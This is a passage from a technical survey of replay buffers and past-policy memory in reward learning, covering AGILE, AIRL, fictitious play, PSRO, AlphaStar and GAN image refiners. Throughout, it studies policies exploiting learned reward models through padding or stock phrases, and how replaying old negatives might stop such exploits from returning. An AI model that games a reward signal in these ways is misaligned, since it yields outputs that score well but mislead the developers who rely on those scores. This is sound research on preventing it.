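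AGILE therefore ranks the situations in the buffer by the reward model's score and trains only on the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping the bottom 25% worked best, and the agent completed 99.5% of its tasks. When Bahdanau and colleagues kept more, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

The rule is less suitable for language models. An episode in the grid lasted 30 steps, and even a perfect agent spends some of them reaching the goal, so the buffer always contains real negatives. A language model's buffer stores only finished responses. If nearly all of them are good, the bottom quarter will be mostly good too.

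A bigger problem is that AGILE's rule can remove the outputs that historical negatives are meant to preserve. If the reward model no longer penalizes padding, padded answers will rank near the top of the buffer, and the filter will drop them. Weighting by loss has the opposite weakness, because it favors good answers along with exploits. Both get high scores from the reward model, so the score cannot separate them.

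A filter for a long-memory buffer needs independent evidence, for example from an exact checker, a separate judge or human spot checks. Old checkpoints of the reward model might also help, since some of them should give a padded answer a low score, while most should give a good answer a high one. This needs testing, because old checkpoints have their own blind spots.

### Buffers of positives

In *AIRL-S*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a replay buffer for positives instead of negatives. They sample solutions to mathematics and other problems from the policy, store those with the correct final answer, and train a discriminator to score them above the policy's current outputs. During training they remove low-quality entries and add newly found correct solutions. All the negatives come from the current policy, so this is still latest-only training, and the buffer does not preserve the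 penalty for old failures.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) also uses policy outputs as positives. Its method, R-AIRL, compares the final answer in each of the policy's reasoning traces with the expert's answer. Traces with matching answers join the expert's traces as positives, and the others become negatives. Because both groups then include the policy's writing, the reward model can't rely on style to tell them apart.

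Both methods avoid labeling correct answers as negatives, but they count a solution with a correct final answer as a positive even if it has a flaw such as padding. If the policy later stops padding while padded solutions remain among the positives, padding will be more common in the positives than in the negatives, and the ideal score for padding will rise.

In R-AIRL, Fanconi and colleagues also create negatives by inserting errors into expert traces while keeping the expert's style. These corrupted traces could be useful in a buffer because they remain available throughout training, whatever the policy currently produces. Developers could also create negatives for known failures by adding padding or a stock phrase to demonstrations. These would form a permanent set, exempt from eviction.

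### Pseudocode and costs

The following loop uses the pairwise loss and replaces some fresh outputs with old ones from a reservoir. C is the reservoir's capacity and `rho` is the replay share.

```
reservoir = empty list
seen = 0

for each training step:
    prompts, demos = next batch
    groups = sample 8 responses per prompt from the policy

    fresh = empty list
    for each prompt x with demonstration d:
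        y = one random response from the group for x
        if y is valid:
            add (x, d, y, step number) to fresh

    k = min(floor(rho * size(fresh)), size(reservoir))
    batch = (size(fresh) - k) random entries from fresh
            + k random entries from reservoir

    if accuracy of reward model on fresh < threshold:
        update reward model on batch with Bradley-Terry loss

    rewards = reward model scores for all responses in groups
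    update policy with GRPO on groups and rewards

    for each entry in fresh:
        seen = seen + 1
        if size(reservoir) < C:
            add entry to reservoir
        else:
            j = random whole number from 1 to seen
            if j <= C:
                reservoir[j] = entry
```

The loop samples from the reservoir before adding the latest outputs, so all replayed entries come from earlier steps. Ma et al. and Cai et al. use the same order. The accuracy check uses only fresh outputs. The reservoir keeps filling even when the reward model skips an update.

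Small changes produce the other designs. A version that adds old outputs instead of replacing fresh ones uses all of `fresh` and then adds the k old entries. A FIFO buffer stores every new entry and deletes the oldest when it exceeds its capacity.

Replay adds almost no compute when old outputs replace fresh ones, since the reward model processes the same number of examples. When old outputs are added to the batch instead, the compute needed to train the reward model rises in proportion, which matters most if the reward model is much larger than the policy. Replay also takes more compute with a critic that reasons before it judges, because every additional entry requires a new chain of reasoning. Cai and colleagues found that their training steps took 15% longer than steps with an exact checker on arithmetic puzzles and 32% longer on mathematics. Those figures include all of the critic's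 overhead, so the buffer accounts for only part of the increase.

Replay buffers need little storage. An entry with 1,000 tokens of text takes up roughly 4 kilobytes. At that size, the 4,096 entries that Ma and colleagues keep would need about 16 megabytes, and the 512,000 outputs that Bou and colleagues keep would need about 2 gigabytes. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The entire history of the 1,000-step example would fit in about 1 gigabyte, so developers can keep every output on disk and decide later which ones to replay.

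## Keeping whole past policies: fictitious play and self-play populations

A replay buffer keeps the text that earlier policies wrote. Researchers who train game-playing agents often keep the earlier policies themselves and use them as opponents, because a player who responds only to the opponent's latest move can cycle forever. Responding to the opponent's whole history can lead to progress instead.

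### Rock-paper-scissors with and without memory

Suppose two players both open with rock and then follow the same rule. One rule is to play whatever beats the opponent's last move. Another, *fictitious play*, is to choose the move that would earn the most against the average of the opponent's past moves. If two moves tie, the player switches away from the one it just played. The two players always make the same move, so the table shows only one of them.

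| Round | Answering the last move | Answering the average | Average so far under fictitious play: rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 33%, 67%, 0% |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 17%, 33%, 50% |
| 7 | Rock | Rock | 29%, 29%, 43% |
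| 8 | Paper | Rock | 38%, 25%, 38% |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 44%, 22%, 33% |
| 10 | Rock | Paper | 40%, 30%, 30% |

In round 3, for example, the past moves are half rock and half paper. Paper beats rock and ties with paper, so it does better than scissors, which wins and loses equally often.

The player who answers the last move cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. Fictitious play also cycles, playing three rounds of scissors, three of rock and three of paper from round 4 onward. But its average play approaches the equilibrium of one third for each move, and after 100 rounds it is 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors.

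In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, forgetting can look harmless because a player who cycles through the three moves still plays each a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium. The harm becomes visible if paper earns 2 points for beating rock and every other win still earns 1. The equilibrium is then 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. The table compares three lengths of memory in this game. The last column gives the most an opponent could win per round, on average, against someone who picks moves at random in each row's proportions.

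| What the player answers | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's best average win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last move | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| The last four moves | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.125 |
| All past moves, after 100 rounds | 25% | 27% | 48% | 0.02 |

A short memory helps, but its average stays away from the equilibrium however long the game lasts.

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. Her theorem covers only the averages, and the latest move may keep changing forever, as it does here. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes a version of fictitious play for learning agents that can weight the past evenly or favor recent opponents. A reservoir buffer corresponds to even weights, and a FIFO buffer to an extreme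 preference for recent opponents.

### Replay as follow-the-leader

A reward model that trains on the pooled outputs of all past policies follows one half of fictitious play. Write L(r, π) for the average loss of reward model r when its negatives come from policy π. If the buffer holds equally many outputs from policies π₁ to π_t, the loss on the buffer is

(1/t) × [ L(r, π₁) + … + L(r, π_t) ] = L(r, π̄)

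where π̄ is the mixture that picks one of the t policies at random for each response. The two sides are equal because the loss is an average over negatives. If one past policy pads 30% of its answers and two others never pad, the reward model trains as if it faced a single policy that pads 10%.

Choosing the option with the lowest total loss over all past rounds is called *follow-the-leader*, a standard rule in online learning theory. Most replay designs give extra weight to the latest policy. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to choose opponents. It picks the latest version with probability p and otherwise picks uniformly among the older ones, so 1 − p corresponds to the replay share.

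The policy trains only against the current reward model, so the other half of fictitious play is missing. Rock-paper-scissors shows what can happen when only one side uses past play. Suppose the reward model's side plays the best response to the average of the policy's past moves, and the policy then plays the move that beats that response. The policy wins every round. Its moves still average a third each, because the other side keeps countering whichever move the policy has overused, but its latest move never settles. Using past policies on the reward side therefore doesn't prevent the current policy from exploiting the current reward model. To settle, the policy needs a response with no flaw for the reward model to penalize, like the good answer in the earlier example with three shortcuts.

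Robinson's theorem doesn't cover this kind of training. It assumes that both players remember each other's past play, that each finds an exact best response, and that one player's gain is the other's loss. A reward model takes small gradient steps, and the policy maximizes its own score, which differs from the reward model's loss. The theorem is a reason to try replay, but it doesn't guarantee that replay will work.

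### Early inverse reinforcement learning

The idea of comparing an expert with every past policy is older than GANs. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from an expert's behavior, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early algorithm for it in 2000. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out its steps for the case where only recordings of the expert are available:

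1. Start a set of policies with one random policy.
2. Look for a reward under which the expert outscores the policies in the set by the largest total margin.
3. Find the best policy for that reward.
4. Stop if the expert's lead over the new policy is small enough. Otherwise, add the policy to the set and return to step 2.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with each weight between −1 and 1. The algorithm never removes a policy from the set, and it doubles the negative margin of any policy that outscores the expert.

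Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also kept every policy, but they maximized the smallest margin instead of the total. They noted that this is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups, with the expert labeled 1 and all past policies labeled −1. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* also describes Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that separates the expert from every strategy found so far.

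The choice between the total and the smallest margin matters when past policies fail in opposite ways. Suppose length is the only feature. Demonstrations average 300 tokens, nine past policies average 200, and one that pads its answers averages 400. Rewarding length gives the expert a lead of 100 over each of the nine short policies and a deficit of 100 against the padded one. The Ng and Russell rule doubles the deficit, but the total is still 900 − 200 = 700, so the rule rewards length and scores padding above the demonstrations.

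Under Abbeel and Ng's rule, any weight on length would make at least one policy score higher than the expert, so the best weight is zero. A zero weight neither rewards nor penalizes padding. Like the linear discriminator in the Dirac-GAN, a reward that only rises or falls with length cannot favor a length in the middle.

The algorithm would now stop, because an even mixture of short and padded answers averages 300 tokens, just as the demonstrations do. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm always reaches such a stopping point. With k features, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less, and a tolerance ε, the number of iterations is at most of the order

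k / [(1 − γ)² ε²] × log( k / [(1 − γ) ε] )

When it stops, at least one policy in the set comes within ε of the expert's performance, provided the true reward is also a weighted sum of the features. Which policy that is depends on the true reward, which nobody knows. If longer answers were always better, for instance, the padded policy would beat the expert.

Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest that a person examine the policies and choose one, and they show that the person needs to examine at most k + 1. The alternative is to pick a policy at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that make the average features match the expert's. The guarantee covers this mixture, but in the length example the mixture gives only answers that are too short or too long. The guarantee doesn't help there because the true reward favors a middle length, which a weighted sum of this one feature cannot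 express.

### Populations of policies

Later work in games made the choice of mixture an explicit part of the algorithm. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each player starts with one random policy, and the following steps repeat:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the results in a table.
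2. Use the table to give each stored policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the store.

Step 2 can follow several older rules. Putting all the probability on the latest finished policy gives iterated best response, which cycled in rock-paper-scissors. Equal probabilities give fictitious play. The *double oracle* algorithm uses an equilibrium of the table. If the only opponent is still learning, the result is ordinary independent training, the closest match to latest-only training of a reward model.

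Lanctot and colleagues found that independently trained agents adapted too closely to their training partners. In a game of laser tag, two agents trained together earned a combined 30.4 points on the smallest map. When the researchers paired agents from runs that differed only in random seed, the total fell to 20.0. The table shows this drop on three maps. The population method here is a form of PSRO that needs less computation. It trains ten levels of policies in parallel, each against a mixture of policies from the levels below.

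| Map | Independent training | Population, using the mixture | Population, using only the top policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 63% | 8.2% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 72% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Training against a population made the agents much less dependent on one partner, and a few levels provided most of the benefit. On the last map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6% and five cut it to 15.6%, about as low as ten levels did. But the experiment is about agents adapting too closely to a current partner, so it doesn't show that they had forgotten earlier ones.

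Weighting past policies equally did well in a small version of poker. Neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network on the average of its past behavior, learned more slowly at first than the PSRO methods but ended with a strategy that was harder to exploit. The PSRO methods won more from weak, fixed opponents.

### How large systems choose past opponents

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which the agent forgets how to handle a variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

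Each old version had a quality score, and versions with low scores appeared less often. When the current agent beat version i, that version's score fell by

0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of old versions and pᵢ is the probability of drawing version i. Dividing by pᵢ means that a rarely drawn version loses more per defeat, so all versions that the agent always beats lose points at the same average rate. A win for the old version left its score unchanged. If the agent forgot how to beat an old version, that version would become more common only as the scores of others fell.

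AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained more often against old versions of itself that it struggled to beat. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls this method *prioritized fictitious self-play*. If the current agent beats an old version a fraction x of the time, that version gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p favors difficult opponents more strongly. The table shows the chance of drawing each of three old versions.

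| Sampling rule | Agent wins 90% | Agent wins 50% | Agent wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| p = ½ | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |

A version that the agent always beats gets no games. Uniform sampling would waste many games on such opponents and could let the agent ignore a rare strategy that defeats it. For agents that would otherwise face opponents far above their level, Vinyals and colleagues favored even matches by weighting each opponent by x(1 − x) instead, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent.

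AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against past players chosen by the priority rule. The remaining 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to past *main exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. Vinyals and colleagues explain that if there were no such opponents, these games went to ordinary self-play.

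The league also had *league exploiters*, which looked for weaknesses shared by the whole population. Both kinds of exploiter periodically restarted from a policy trained on human games. In a simplified setup with one map and one matchup, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding both kinds raised it to 1,824. Exploiters can expose an agent to strategies that none of its past selves have used. A developer of reward models could similarly train a separate policy against the current reward model and add its bad outputs to the negatives.

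Smaller projects have used the priority rule without the league. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, applies it with p = ½ to a reservoir of one agent's checkpoints. The agent plays 80% of its games against its current policy, as in OpenAI Five.

### What memory gains and costs

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in the same simplified setup, without exploiters. They measured playing strength with Elo ratings, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. To measure forgetting, they took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

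| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by priority | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half past by priority | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play, in which the agent played only current agents, produced a strong agent but led to the most forgetting. Playing only past versions reduced forgetting but left the agent 376 rating points weaker, which corresponds to winning about one game in ten against the self-play agent. The agent trained on an even mixture of current and past opponents forgot the least and was rated 21 points above the self-play agent, which corresponds to winning about 53% of games. This is the clearest evidence from games for keeping both current and past opponents, and it also shows that an agent can forget a good deal and still become strong.

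How far back to go depends on the task. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), simulated robots learned to wrestle by playing against past versions of themselves, drawn evenly from windows of different lengths. The resulting agents then played one another, and the table gives each agent's average win rate. Draws were possible.

| Training opponents | Humanoid | Four-legged "ant" |
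|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Entire history | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest version gave the worst result for both bodies. Using the whole history worked best for the ant, while using only the recent half worked best for the humanoid. Each setting apparently had only one training run per body, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. The researchers suggest that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so there is little to learn from beating it. Early policies can be similarly uninformative for reward models, because their gibberish is easy to score low and takes up space in the batch.

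Training against past opponents doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) tested this in a card game with hidden hands. An agent trained against its current policy beat the strongest scripted opponent in 43.5% of games, compared with 40.6% for one trained against saved checkpoints. With a different learning algorithm, the win rates were 32.5% and 28.8%, respectively. The paper attributes the gap to a limited training budget, in which old opponents diluted the learning signal, and suggests that opponent diversity may help more in longer runs. This fits the AlphaStar result, where training only on past versions lowered playing strength. The tests used fixed scripted opponents, so they don't measure whether the agents had forgotten how to beat their past selves.

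### Self-play with language models

Recent self-play methods for language models often use only the current model. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one model as both a challenger that writes tasks and a solver that answers them, because a separate adversary would need extra memory and could make training unstable. Sharing weights between the two roles does not preserve earlier challengers.

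*R-Diverse* (2026) describes a problem that such memory might address. Systems that train a question generator together with a solver often require diversity only within the current batch, so the generator can meet the requirement in every batch while returning to kinds of questions it used in earlier iterations. The paper calls this "cross-iteration mode cycling". This setting is closer to reward learning than a board game is, because the outputs are text, but the cycling happens in the questions and not in a policy exploiting a reward model trained on demonstrations.

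Some language-model training selects opponents from a pool. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared four selection rules on MATH, a set of competition math problems. A model trained alone scored 0.857. Gradually concentrating on harder opponents gave 0.878, while choosing opponents with the largest difference in strength gave 0.861, the lowest of the four rules. The paper suggests that too many very hard opponents made training noisy. This is only weak evidence against copying AlphaStar's strongest priority weights, because the default rule ran for eight iterations and the others for two. The pool also seems to have contained different models rather than past versions of one model, so the experiment doesn't test whether keeping past policies helps.

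### Stored text or stored checkpoints

Training a game agent against its past policies requires storing the whole policies, because an opponent must react to new moves. A reward model's negatives don't have to react to anything, so if the prompts stay the same, a past policy's saved responses are as good a sample of it as new ones would be, and they take up almost no storage.

Stored text is less useful when the prompts change. Suppose a policy padded its answers early in training, when every prompt was a short factual question, and developers later add requests for code. The buffer contains no padded code, so the reward model has to generalize from padded factual answers. A stored checkpoint of that policy could answer the new prompts and might pad those answers too. It could also generate new examples when the reward model is memorizing a small buffer after repeated replay.

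Keeping past policies requires extra storage and sampling. Twenty full checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter policy take up 280 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged, take up much less. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common rank-16 design adds 2 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 131,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million, or less than 1%. At that ratio, each stored policy would need about 110 megabytes. This works only if developers train the policy as an adapter from the start.

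Sampling from old checkpoints is the larger burden because it recurs at every step. Ma and colleagues replay 128 stored outputs per step alongside 256 new responses. Generating those 128 from old checkpoints instead would increase sampling by half. A compromise that needs less sampling is to replay stored text by default and use a few checkpoints to refresh the buffer whenever the set of prompts changes.

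Stored sets also allow a version of AlphaStar's priority rule that uses the reward model's accuracy on each set instead of a win rate. In the earlier worked example, the reward model after round 3 was 57% accurate on the padded responses from round 1 and 83% accurate on the stock phrases from round 2. With p = 1, the padded responses would make up 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.17) ≈ 72% of replay. Unlike weights fixed when an output enters the buffer, a set's weight would rise when the reward model began to forget that set.

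But accuracy is also low on old outputs that are as good as the demonstrations, so this rule would replay many of them. AlphaStar reserves places for players that the agent *used to* beat, which suggests a better measure. Each set could be replayed in proportion to how far accuracy on it has dropped from the best that any earlier reward model reached. Here the drops are 33 points for padding and 5 for the stock phrase, so padding would get 87% of replay. Good outputs that no reward model could ever tell apart from the demonstrations would show little drop. The rule needs testing, and it could still work badly late in a successful run, when accuracy may fall on every old set at once.

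### Memory for the policy, and the policy to deploy

Full fictitious play would also train the policy against all past reward models, by rewarding it with their average score. An exploit would then have to score well under most of them, which is one argument for the ensembles of discriminators discussed in a later section. However, old reward models were not trained on new failures. If ten reward models count equally and only the latest penalizes an exploit by 4 points, the average penalty is 0.4. Every stored reward model also has to score every response, so using ten of them takes ten times as much compute for scoring.

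Even if the policy and the reward model each trained against the other's past versions and their averages converged, developers would still have to decide what to deploy. Picking a past policy at random for each conversation would reproduce the average policy, including its early mistakes. In the earlier example of a failure that lasted 50 steps, the average policy at step 1,000 would still show the failure in 5% of responses. Training one network to imitate the average, as neural fictitious self-play does, would preserve that failure rate.

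A language model can mix its responses, unlike a player who must commit to rock, paper or scissors, so a single policy can match the demonstrator without being combined with earlier ones. Fictitious play doesn't guarantee that the latest policy will do so. In the laser tag results, the top policy did worse than the mixture on two maps and better on the third. Developers can compare several late checkpoints on an independent measure of quality and deploy the best one, much as Abbeel and Ng proposed leaving the final choice to a person.

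## What replay did in image generation and robot control

Language-model researchers borrowed replay from image generation and robot control. Researchers there adopted it for three reasons: to need fewer interactions with an environment, to make discriminator updates less noisy, and to stop the discriminator from forgetting old failures. Few of their experiments changed only the discriminator's data, so it is often hard to tell which of these benefits, if any, replay provided.

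### Keeping old artifacts out of images

The clearest comparison comes from Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*. They wanted to train a network to estimate where a person is looking, and had 1.2 million computer-generated images of eyes with known gaze directions, but the images did not look real. They therefore trained a *refiner*, a network that edits each generated image, against a discriminator trained to tell the edited images from photographs. A penalty on pixel changes helped preserve the gaze direction.

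Shrivastava and colleagues warned that a discriminator trained on only the latest images could make training diverge, and that the refiner could bring back artifacts the discriminator had forgotten. To prevent this, they drew half of the discriminator's edited images from the current refiner and half from a buffer of earlier edited images. Their work came two years before the studies of forgetting in GANs by Liang and colleagues and by Thanh-Tung and Tran.

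After each update, new images overwrite randomly chosen images in the buffer, so it is neither a FIFO buffer nor a reservoir. If 256 new images enter a buffer of 2,560, each stored image has a 10% chance of being overwritten at each update. About 35% of a given batch remains after 10 updates and 0.5% after 50, whereas a FIFO buffer would drop the whole batch at once.

To test the buffer, Shrivastava and colleagues trained gaze estimators on the edited images and measured their errors on real photographs.

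| Training images | Average gaze error |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.2° |
| Edited, discriminator trained without the buffer | 12.2° |
| Edited, discriminator trained with the buffer | 7.8° |

Without the buffer, editing the images made the results worse and left obvious artifacts around the corners of the eyes. Adding the buffer cut the error by more than a third. Old images replaced new ones in the discriminator's batches, so larger batches don't explain the improvement.

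This is good evidence that replay helped on this task, but it doesn't establish why. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the discriminator on old images, and the artifacts in the final images may never have gone away. The comparison also covers only one dataset. The ratio of updates could matter too, but the paper gives the number of refiner updates per discriminator update as both "twice" and 50 in the same sentence. If 50 is right, the refiner could change a lot between discriminator updates, which would make training on only the latest images unusually fragile.

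*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced CycleGAN, which turns horses into zebras and photographs into paintings. It adopted the same idea, using a buffer of just 50 images to reduce oscillation during training. The paper tests the parts of its loss but not the buffer. With the adversarial loss alone, the generator collapsed and produced the same label map for every photograph. The buffer was apparently in place in those runs, so it did not prevent the collapse.

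### Getting more out of each robot movement

In robot control, old samples are valuable because new ones are expensive. Guided cost learning, the method of Finn and colleagues, had to work on a physical robot, so it kept the samples from every iteration and used all of them to update the reward. (They learned a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.)

Their model assumes that the expert produces a movement τ with probability

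p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

where r is the reward and Z is the total of exp(r) over all possible movements. Nobody can list all possible movements, so the method estimates Z from samples. Each update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the samples. The push on each sample is proportional to

exp(r(τ)) / q̄(τ)

where q̄ is the average probability of that movement under all the policies so far.

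This weighting helps correct the reward model when it starts to rate a bad stored movement too highly. Suppose two stored movements have the same q̄ and rewards of −2 and −5. The first gets e³ ≈ 20 times as much weight as the second. If the second movement's reward then drifts up to −2, its weight rises to match the first's, and the next updates push its reward back down. Importance weights based on the current policy would leave such a movement with almost no influence.

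Finn and colleagues had a PR2 robot pour almonds from one cup into another. Learning the reward took 75 samples for one position of the target cup and 130 for another. The success rate, based on the share of almonds that reached the cup, was 84.7%, compared with 10% for an earlier method that did not adapt its samples to the reward. However, the two methods differ in how they choose samples as well as in whether they accumulate them. In a separate test on a simulated moving point, dropping the weights made the learned movements too varied, but no experiment dropped the old samples.

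Keeping every sample also did not produce a reward that worked everywhere. When Finn and colleagues reused a learned reward to train policies for new cup positions, the success rate was only 34%. They suggest that the demonstrations covered too little of the variation in the task. A buffer contains only samples from earlier policies, so it gives the reward model no data on situations that none of them reached.

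Discriminator-Actor-Critic, by Kostrikov and colleagues, also reuses samples to reduce the number of interactions needed. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded expert steps, but it may need 25 million practice steps. Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed about a tenth as many on average. After each episode, it updates the discriminator once for every step of that episode. If the negatives came only from the latest episode, the discriminator could easily memorize it over that many updates.

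The saving doesn't measure the effect of replay on the discriminator, because Kostrikov and colleagues changed several things at once. They replaced GAIL's policy algorithm with one that can learn from old data, added a gradient penalty because a discriminator trained from a buffer overfits easily, and trained the discriminator to score the state after an episode ends. A policy algorithm that reuses its data would probably need fewer steps whatever negatives the discriminator used.

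### Rewards for training a new policy

According to an appendix to Fu and colleagues' paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a reward that has forgotten earlier policies is hard to use for training another policy from scratch. They mixed in old negatives to reduce this problem "somewhat", rather than to prevent cycling.

This matters for AIRL because it is meant to learn reusable rewards. In one test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy with the same reward. The table shows the new policies' scores. The whole-sequence method failed on most of their ordinary tasks.

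| Reward used for the new policy | Score |
|---|---|
| AIRL, scoring only the robot's state | 130.3 |
| Whole-sequence method, scoring only states | −43.4 |
| Whole-sequence method, scoring states and actions | −44.8 |
| The task's true reward | 315.5 |

The whole-sequence method failed even though both methods used negatives from the last 20 iterations, so replay cannot explain the difference between them. Fu and colleagues report no run without the old negatives, so the effect of those negatives on the reward is unknown.

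On tasks that did not involve reusing the reward, AIRL scored about the same as GAIL. Its average was 12% higher in HalfCheetah and 9% lower for the four-legged robot. The appendix mentions old negatives for AIRL and the whole-sequence method, but not for GAIL. If GAIL trained without them, training on only the latest negatives worked about as well on these tasks as including old ones. That also fits the result from Luo and colleagues, whose GAIL policies matched the expert even though the final discriminators could not train new policies.

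### Changing only the discriminator's buffer

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks, including walking, opening a door and hammering a nail. Each agent used a random combination of settings. The discriminator's and policy's buffer sizes varied independently, so their effects can be separated. The discriminator's buffer held 300,000, 1 million or 3 million steps and discarded the oldest first.

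The largest buffers worked best, but every buffer tested held a long history, and no group trained on only the latest data. The smallest buffer held 300,000 steps. In the main experiment, the networks trained on one batch for each step of practice, so that buffer spanned about 300,000 updates. On the door and hammer tasks, where an episode lasts 200 steps, it held 1,500 episodes.

Fast learning also raises an agent's score. Orsini and colleagues tested each agent ten times during training and averaged the results, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert. Suppose an agent scores 0.3, 0.7, then 1.0 six times, and 0.7 in the last two tests. Its average is 0.84. An agent that climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1.0 averages only 0.55, although it finishes higher. A large buffer could therefore produce a higher average than a small one by speeding up early learning, and a return to old failures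 near the end would lower that average only slightly.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the worry about bias. With uniform sampling from millions of steps, the current policy supplies almost none of the negatives, so the replay share is close to 1. In theory, this should push the policy well past the demonstrator. That may do little harm in these tasks, because moving further from clumsy early behavior often means running faster or falling less. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best 5% of agents finished with scores of at least 1.20, though it is unclear whether replay contributed. A policy that overshoots a demonstrator's writing style would not benefit in the same way.

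The only comparison here with a short memory comes from training without demonstrations. Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere*, taught a simulated four-legged robot a range of skills. The robot receives a code for a skill, and a discriminator predicts the code from the robot's position. The policy receives more reward when the prediction is better, so different codes come to produce different movements.

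Imagawa and colleagues trained one set of discriminators on the entire buffer and another on only the latest 100,000 steps, or 200 episodes. In theory, they expected recent data to be better, except that there was less of it. But with recent data, the error of the network that estimates future rewards was more likely to grow. They suggest that forgetting may have made the discriminator's outputs unstable, but they did not test this, and using fewer examples could have had a similar effect. Even with the full buffer, one of five runs failed to learn.

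In both experiments, unlike in most language-model training, the policy itself learns from old data, with rewards from the current discriminator. If the discriminator has forgotten what early behavior looks like, it gives the policy bad rewards immediately, even if the policy never behaves that way again. In GRPO, the policy trains only on fresh responses, so forgetting does no harm until an old failure reappears. Large buffers may have helped in control partly by preventing bad rewards on old data, a problem GRPO doesn't have.

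### Telling the three reasons apart

These systems are sometimes treated as a single body of evidence for replay, but each reason for using it predicts a different result.

| Reason for replay | What should improve | A test that isolates it | Closest test here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving interactions | Performance after a fixed amount of practice | Same policy algorithm, with and without old negatives | Orsini and colleagues, who compared only buffer sizes |
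| Reducing variance | Agreement between reward models from repeated runs | Add old negatives in some runs and the same number of fresh ones in others | None |
| Preventing forgetting | Accuracy on old failures, and how often they return | Compare accuracy on old outputs that neither reward model trained on | Shrivastava and colleagues, who measured only the final result |

Training with extra fresh negatives is especially useful for testing whether old negatives help by reducing variance or by preventing forgetting. Suppose a reward model trains on 256 fresh negatives per step, and adding 256 old ones improves the policy. If adding 256 more fresh ones instead gives the same improvement, the reward model probably needed more data. If only the old ones help, they are more likely preventing forgetting. This test would take a lot of robot time, but with a language model it only requires sampling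 more responses.

The reasons for replay can also conflict. Recent outputs are better for reducing variance because they resemble the current policy and add little bias, but preventing forgetting means keeping outputs that look nothing like the current policy.

### What is different for language models

The discriminators in these experiments were small and trained from scratch. The one in Discriminator-Actor-Critic had two layers of 100 units, and the best setting that Orsini and colleagues found had one layer of 64 units. The discriminator for eye images had five convolutional layers. Large pretrained reward models may forget less, so replay could help them less than it helped the eye-image discriminator.

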